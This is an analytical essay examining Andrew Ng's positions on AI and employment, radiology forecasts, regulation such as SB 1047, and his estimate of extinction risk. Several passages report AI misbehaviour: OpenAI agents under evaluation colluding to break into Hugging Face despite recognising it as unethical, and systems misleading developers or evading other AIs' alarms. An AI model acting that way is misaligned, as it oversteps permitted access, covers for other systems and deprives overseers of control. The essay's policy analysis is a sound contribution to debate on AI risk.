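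Ng's view changed in stages. In *Andrew Ng on AI's Potential Effect on the Labor Force*, a Wall Street Journal interview from about early 2024, he described a job as a bundle of tasks. He said a job is probably "decently safe" if AI automates 20 or 30% of its tasks, though someone who uses AI may replace someone who doesn't. He still expected some job losses, named customer service as the work AI was disrupting most, and said he was "a little bit nervous" about retraining. The AI Corner quotes a later version of the argument, in which AI does 30 to 40% of many jobs and the work left to people becomes more valuable.

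Ng was still hedging his forecast about jobs in February 2026, but had stopped three months later. In the February article, *How AI Is Affecting the Job Market*, Ng (2026) wrote that fears of job loss had "so far" been overblown because AI "just doesn't work that well yet". He acknowledged that losses might grow, and expected call-centre operators, translators and voice actors to struggle.

This is mainly a change of emphasis. Ng has always predicted both displacement and new jobs, and a low unemployment rate is compatible with both. The task analysis and steady hiring gave him reasons to worry less than in 2017, but neither explains why he went from "so far" to "there will be no" within three months, while AI kept improving. He also changed his remedy. In 2017 he wanted the government to support people while they retrained, whereas in his 2026 letters he mostly urges workers to learn AI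 skills themselves, and in the February one he links to DeepLearning.AI's own courses.

### Radiology as a test case

Ng's best-known career advice came from the January 2017 talk. "If you're planning for a 40-year career in radiology," he said, "that's not a good plan." At Aspen he said a graduating radiologist could have "a perfectly good 5-year career", maybe ten years, but not forty years doing "that same radiology job".

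In November 2017 Ng's Stanford group published what looked like supporting evidence. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a 121-layer neural network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It was a standard example of supervised learning, with the image as A and the presence or absence of pneumonia as B. The images came from a public collection of 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients. Software labelled them by searching radiologists' written reports for the names of diseases, so doctors did not label each training image individually.

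For the test, four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labelled 420 other images. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared the radiologists with CheXNet using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged scans that really show the disease) with recall (the share of diseased scans that the reader flags). With precision *P* and recall *R*, F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If ten scans show pneumonia and a reader flags ten, four of them correctly, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.4.

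CheXNet scored 0.435, and the four radiologists averaged 0.387. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.005 to 0.084, which barely excludes zero. One radiologist scored 0.442, slightly higher than CheXNet.

The low scores partly reflect how the test defined a correct answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each reader against the other four readers' labels in turn, rather than against confirmed diagnoses, and averaged the results. CheXNet's score therefore measures its agreement with four radiologists, while each radiologist's score measures agreement with three colleagues and CheXNet. Pneumonia is hard to identify on an X-ray, and the radiologists often disagreed, so their average of 0.387 doesn't mean that they missed most cases.

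The test also left out information that doctors normally have. Neither the radiologists nor CheXNet saw the patient's history or a side view, which up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require. The result was good evidence that a network could match specialists on one narrow reading task. It was much weaker evidence about radiologists' careers because, as Ng said in the 2024 interview, they also take patient histories, consult with patients, train younger doctors and operate the machines.

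Radiologists have kept their jobs so far. American residency programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, even though the Food and Drug Administration had by then authorised hundreds of AI tools for the field. Ng's forecast runs until 2057, and he may still be right that the job will change beyond recognition. But it has been poor career advice. Someone who finished training in 2017 is now in the tenth year of a career that remains in demand, and a student who avoided the field because of Ng's warning would have missed it.

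### Who is missing from the unemployment rate

Radiologists are experienced workers who do many kinds of tasks, and such workers have done well in the age of AI. The 2026 data are more worrying for people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms, which had 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect.

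These records support Ng's overall claim. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment grew by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

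This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. An Irish government report also found that labour markets were adjusting to AI "mainly through changes in hiring and entry", according to Gizmodo.

That is why Ng's 4.3% unemployment figure can't settle the question. In a labour force of 1,000 people, that rate means 43 are unemployed. If young people would normally hold 20 jobs in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall removes four of those jobs. If all four people who would have had them keep looking for work, unemployment rises to 4.7%. If two take jobs in cafés, one goes back to university and one keeps looking, it rises only to 4.4%. Either increase could easily have another cause, and the two in cafés count as employed although they never started the careers they trained for.

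Economists dispute how much of the gap AI caused. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. But the gap has since widened from 15% to 19%, long after rates peaked. It also persists when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. However, the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) says it cannot yet definitively answer whether AI is the cause.

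Evidence from other countries is just as inconclusive. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), finds that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. According to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline, and hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Not all employers share Ng's near-term optimism. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 firms surveyed in early 2026 by the Banque de France, the French central bank, expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the following three years.

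Software engineering, Ng's main example, shows the same split by age. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that data from the hiring site Indeed showed rising demand for software engineers. But *The CS Degree Isn't Dead. The Entry-Level Pipeline Is* (Jenney, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent computer science graduates at 6.1%. Ng had noticed this problem in September 2025, when he blamed universities that had not yet adapted their courses to AI in *AI Skills Are Redefining What Makes a Great Developer*. Outdated courses may partly explain the problem for programmers, but they can't easily explain the age gap that remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer jobs.

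Whether AI engineering booms depends on how much more software people will want once it is cheaper to make. In the February letter, Ng described a project that used to need eight engineers and might now need two. If that became typical, companies would have to start four times as many projects to employ the same number of engineers. Ng thinks they will, because most businesses have a long backlog of ideas. He also predicted far more jobs for AI engineers in general, in a post about engineers who work inside client companies to adapt AI to their needs. He gave no number or date for the boom, so that forecast is too vague to score. His claim that there will be no jobs apocalypse has been right so far but remains open.

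The gap among young workers also raises a problem for Ng's 2017 proposal to pay the unemployed to study. This would help a truck driver who loses a job to a machine, but many of the people now missing from occupations exposed to AI have only just finished studying. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose for experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. More courses would give graduates more textbook knowledge, but they need a first job to gain practical knowledge, so subsidizing employers who hire and train beginners would probably help them more.

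## How the comparison supports Ng's position on regulation

Ng wants governments to regulate what people do with AI and to leave AI models largely alone. He bases this on the electricity comparison, most fully in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* that he gave to a US Senate forum in December 2023. The argument has four steps:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine.
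2. Such a technology has countless uses, most of them good and some of them bad.
3. Whether it does harm depends on how someone uses it.
4. Governments should therefore regulate the uses and not the technology.

Ng therefore favours application-level regulation, which sets rules for particular uses of AI, such as in medical devices. He opposes model-level regulation, which sets rules for developing or releasing a general model, however people later use it.

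Ng used the electric motor to illustrate the difference between a technology and an application. A motor is a technology, and it becomes an application when someone builds it into a blender or a car. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power an armed drone or run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Ng concluded that it makes sense to regulate weapons and medical devices, but not motors. He was criticizing a White House executive order that used the computing power needed to train a model as one measure of its risk.

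### The dispute over SB 1047

Ng used the motor comparison again in 2024 to argue against California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to assess a model's risks before releasing it and be able to shut it down. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers.

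In his letter *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Ng feared that a developer would be liable if someone else used its model to cause, say, $500 million in damage. If the law treated motor makers that way, he wrote, they would close down or make only tiny motors, which might prevent some guided bombs but would also deprive people of blenders, electric cars and dialysis machines. He cited Narayanan and Kapoor for the principle that safety is a property of applications, not models.

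Legislators later softened the bill. The version they passed in August 2024 required developers to take "reasonable care" against catastrophic harm, so misuse by a stranger would not by itself have made a careful company liable. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it did not require companies to get a license or a government agency's permission to train a model.

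Ng still had reason to worry about the bill's effect on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Few start-ups spend $100 million on training, but many build on large open models that other companies release. Ng noted that nobody knew how to stop users from retraining an open model to remove its safeguards, and concluded that no developer could promise that its model was safe. A supporter of the bill could argue from the same fact that if a company cannot recall a model or protect its safeguards, checks for dangerous abilities should happen before release.

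Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Ng wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) and praised Newsom for demanding evidence-based rules. But Newsom had also warned that smaller models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered (quoted in Lovely, *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*). That warning supports Ng's objection to judging models by size, but not his view that the law should leave models alone. A year later California passed SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to be more open about safety.

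### The odds of extinction

The motor argument holds only if a person decides how to use the technology. It does not address the fear that an AI system might act against everyone's wishes, so Ng also needs the premise that the risk of extinction is negligible.

In 2015 Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, eat or drink there. Companies are trying to build AGI, so somebody has to work out how to control it before it arrives. Russell's reply holds even if AGI is decades away, provided the control problem also takes decades to solve. Ng's defenders can say it is hard to design safeguards for a machine nobody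 can yet describe, but that argument was stronger in 2015 than it is now.

For the Senate, Ng offered a calculation covering the next 100 years. One of the world's top AI systems would first have to adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, which he put at less than 1 in 1,000. Other leading AI systems would then have to fail to raise the alarm or stop it, at less than 1 in 100. Finally, the rogue system would have to gain the means to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear weapons, at less than 1 in 100 again. Multiplying the three gives

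1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

At that rate, AI would cause human extinction about once in a billion years. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and admitted that some of its assumptions were debatable, but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

The result is only as reliable as the three guesses. If each were 1 in 10, the result would be 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times higher. The probabilities also depend on one another, because a system that could mislead its own developers would be harder for anyone else to catch and probably better at acquiring weapons. The calculation covers only one route to extinction, so any others would add to the total risk.

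Ng justified the lowest of his three figures by saying that today's systems are "already smart enough to know" that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's own newsletter, The Batch, reports that the agents recognised that the intrusion was unethical but carried on. They also helped one another, whereas Ng, in his calculation, expects AI systems to raise the alarm. The agents were trying to pass a test, which is a very long way from exterminating humanity, but the incident undercuts the reasoning behind two of his three figures.

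Other researchers give much higher odds. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put it above 10%, according to *An Anthropic exit becomes an extinction debate* (Mink, 2026). Both estimates are at least a million times Ng's figure. According to TIME, Ng has talked with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and remains unconvinced.

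Ng objects to settling the matter by averaging experts' opinions, and he is right that people tend to overestimate vivid, unlikely disasters. But when specialists disagree by a factor of a million, nobody, including Ng, has measured the risk. A government has reason to want some rules for models if it doubts that Ng's figure is anywhere near right, even if it doesn't accept Hinton's.

### Who gains from fear

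Ng's other additional premise is about the motives of people who warn about AI. He told the Senate forum that large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to obtain rules, such as licensing, that would "pull up the ladder" behind them and protect them from open-source competitors. He was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. Ng added that non-profits raise money to fight "the phantoms they conjured" and that individuals gain attention and speaking fees. He accepted that some people who warn about AI are sincere.

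Some events of 2026 fit the charge. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as allies on the issue, and each endorsed a version of a Massachusetts safety bill. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, had just come close to the best American models, so the companies faced a real commercial threat. Like Ng, the science writer Philip Ball traces the idea that AI could destroy humanity to the AI industry. His *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) blames the industry for imposing it.

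But the companies have not acted as a united lobby. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that within days of the July report, OpenAI and Google had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign. Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban, and he wrote on Anthropic's website that testing should determine whether open models are riskier.

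SB 1047 also fits poorly with Ng's theory. Much of Big Tech opposed the bill, as did Ng, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, according to Fortune (2024). If the bill would have protected large companies from competition, many of them opposed it despite having a reason to support it. OpenAI later proposed that any federal requirements for AI companies should be voluntary, as Tech Policy Press reported, and voluntary requirements would do little to keep competitors out.

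Hinton answered the charge himself in 2023, saying he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Even some people who reject the warnings believe they are sincere. Karpf (2026) writes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that AI insiders' alarm "isn’t just marketing hype", although he sees no reason for the rest of us to believe them.

Ng has commercial interests of his own. He has run the software company Landing AI. AI Fund, whose start-ups gain from cheap models, republished his Senate statement. In that statement, Ng says one harm of extinction talk is that some students decide not to enter AI, and his teaching company sells courses to such students. These interests don't make him wrong, just as a company's profit from a warning doesn't make the warning false. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, allow that the laboratory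 heads may be self-serving but argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

### What has changed since 2017

Ng has held this position since at least 2017, when he complained in a talk that a "non-virtuous circle of hype" about evil AI was drawing attention away from job losses. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to influence regulation. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) links his remarks to the wave of alarm that began when an Anthropic researcher resigned on 8 September. Reporting by Constantin's publication found that people were imitating one another rather than coordinating a campaign.

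In October, Ng told The Economist's podcast *Inside Tech* that AI poses no significant existential risk, according to RT en Español's *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026). He also complained that alarmism distracts politicians from concrete problems such as fake intimate images, for which he wants strict laws and penalties.

He supports quite a few other rules. In his Senate statement, he calls for safe medical devices and self-driving cars, lending software that doesn't discriminate, and more transparency from large platforms. He also asks Congress to fund government agencies to estimate the odds of various AI disasters. Ng would make the rules stricter as an application reaches more people, so a chatbot with 100 million users would face tougher requirements than a research project with 100. That is a sensible way to limit disinformation, but it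 would do less against bioweapons, because one determined user could be enough.

His 2026 letters give more attention to lobbying. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), he wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction but objected to groups that test which messages will turn the public against AI and then campaign on whatever works, such as jobs, war or the environment. He also backed a White House proposal for federal rules that would override state laws limiting AI development.

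The largest change came in June. Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026) Ng called the danger "a legitimate risk". He still expected defenders to benefit in the long run because they can fix the flaws they find, but attackers may find flaws before defenders fix them. He therefore accepted an executive order under which companies can share their most advanced models with the government, though he thought it "a close call". Sharing is voluntary, but the order covers models rather than particular uses of them.

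In the same letter he compared AI rules with the licences that many American states require for braiding hair, which can take hundreds of hours of training. He would rather have no rules for braiders than excessive ones. That preference is easier to accept for braiding, which can at worst spread lice, than for AI, because Ng had just described a risk that hostile states might exploit.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles, lists "systemic risks" from general-purpose models. Constantin points out that the list includes both the risks Ng wants governments to prioritise, such as cyberattacks and accidents in critical sectors, and the loss of control he dismisses. The list shows that lawmakers can justify rules for models without relying on the risk of extinction, though it isn't evidence that any of the listed risks is real.

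### How governments regulate electricity and aircraft

Governments have long regulated electricity itself. American electrical codes have set standards for wiring since the 1890s, and state commissions supervise power companies and their prices. Federal law even regulates electric motors by horsepower, though to save energy rather than to prevent misuse.

Ng could fairly reply that these rules address fire, electric shock, monopoly and waste, and that nobody expects a power company to stop its customers from building bombs. But this reply leaves him with a weaker principle than the one he started with. Governments regulate electricity where the danger comes from, whether that is the supply or the user. By the same principle, the case for regulating AI models depends on whether some dangers come from the models themselves.

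Some risks arise before anyone builds an application. Mythos could find security flaws before anyone built a product with it. The break-in at Hugging Face is an even clearer case. In his Senate statement, Ng classified a system that a company is still testing in its own data centre as technology, "essentially a piece of math", because no end user has it yet. The OpenAI agents were at that stage, so by Ng's definition the technology did harm before there was any application to regulate.

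Fei-Fei Li, who opposed SB 1047, has made a comparison that allows for such cases. According to R&D World, she pointed out that physicists generally publish their research openly while governments tightly control uranium. Governments can therefore restrict the most dangerous part of a technology without restricting all of it.

Ng regards the July incident as an engineering problem. He told The Economist that AI becomes safer with every fault developers find and fix, as commercial aviation did. According to NetEase's *吴恩达最新播客* (2026), he said in an August podcast that engineers could never control AI perfectly but could make it controllable enough. The Batch also recommended better software engineering and safety practices "rather than a pause in AI development".

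Aviation is a strange model for someone who opposes regulating technology, because regulators must approve an aircraft's design and separately certify its engines before an airline can carry passengers. Critics also object that investigators can learn from a plane crash because most people are still alive afterward, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Ng's answer depends on his premise that extinction is not a serious possibility.

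History doesn't settle the argument between engineers and those who want more caution. *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI* (Maynard, 2026) examines a similar claim by the head of Nvidia against more than thirty case histories of earlier technologies. People missed some early warnings, heeded others and exaggerated others. Ng's favourite example of exaggeration is nuclear power, and he blames oil companies for spreading fear of it. But the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also turned people against it. In *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026), John Thornhill warns that an AI disaster could likewise provoke a public backlash and excessive regulation.

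Many people in the AI industry now want to slow development. BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in the summer of 2026 to pace development. On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", and rival laboratory heads backed him. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposed that Anthropic permanently give outside evaluators the same access as employees and let them publish their findings. He also proposed that democracies coordinate on pacing and that companies that slow down together get protection from antitrust law.

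Ng's suspicion is somewhat plausible here, since an agreement among the leading companies could protect their lead. But a company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to give outsiders the right to publish its failings.

### If AGI comes sooner than Ng expects

Much of Ng's position would still hold if AGI arrived in a few years rather than in "many decades". Fake intimate images would still hurt their victims, and medical devices would still need testing. Large companies would still have reasons to burden their competitors, and training cost would still be a crude measure of danger. Open models would still help researchers and small businesses, although the case for releasing any particular model would depend more on what it could do.

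His estimate of the extinction risk would no longer hold, because it relies on how AI systems behaved in 2023. It is doubtful even if his dates are right, because it covers 100 years, and if AGI arrived in 50, it would be present for the other 50.

His advice to governments would fail too. In June he wrote that those unsure of striking the right balance should "slow down their regulatory impulses" and first form a clear assessment. A government with decades to spare can do that. But California passed SB 53 almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* asks why anyone should expect stricter laws to come faster. If AGI were two years away, a government that waited for a clear assessment would probably have no rules for models when AGI arrived. Engineers would also have less time to fix the faults in one model before companies released a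 more capable one.
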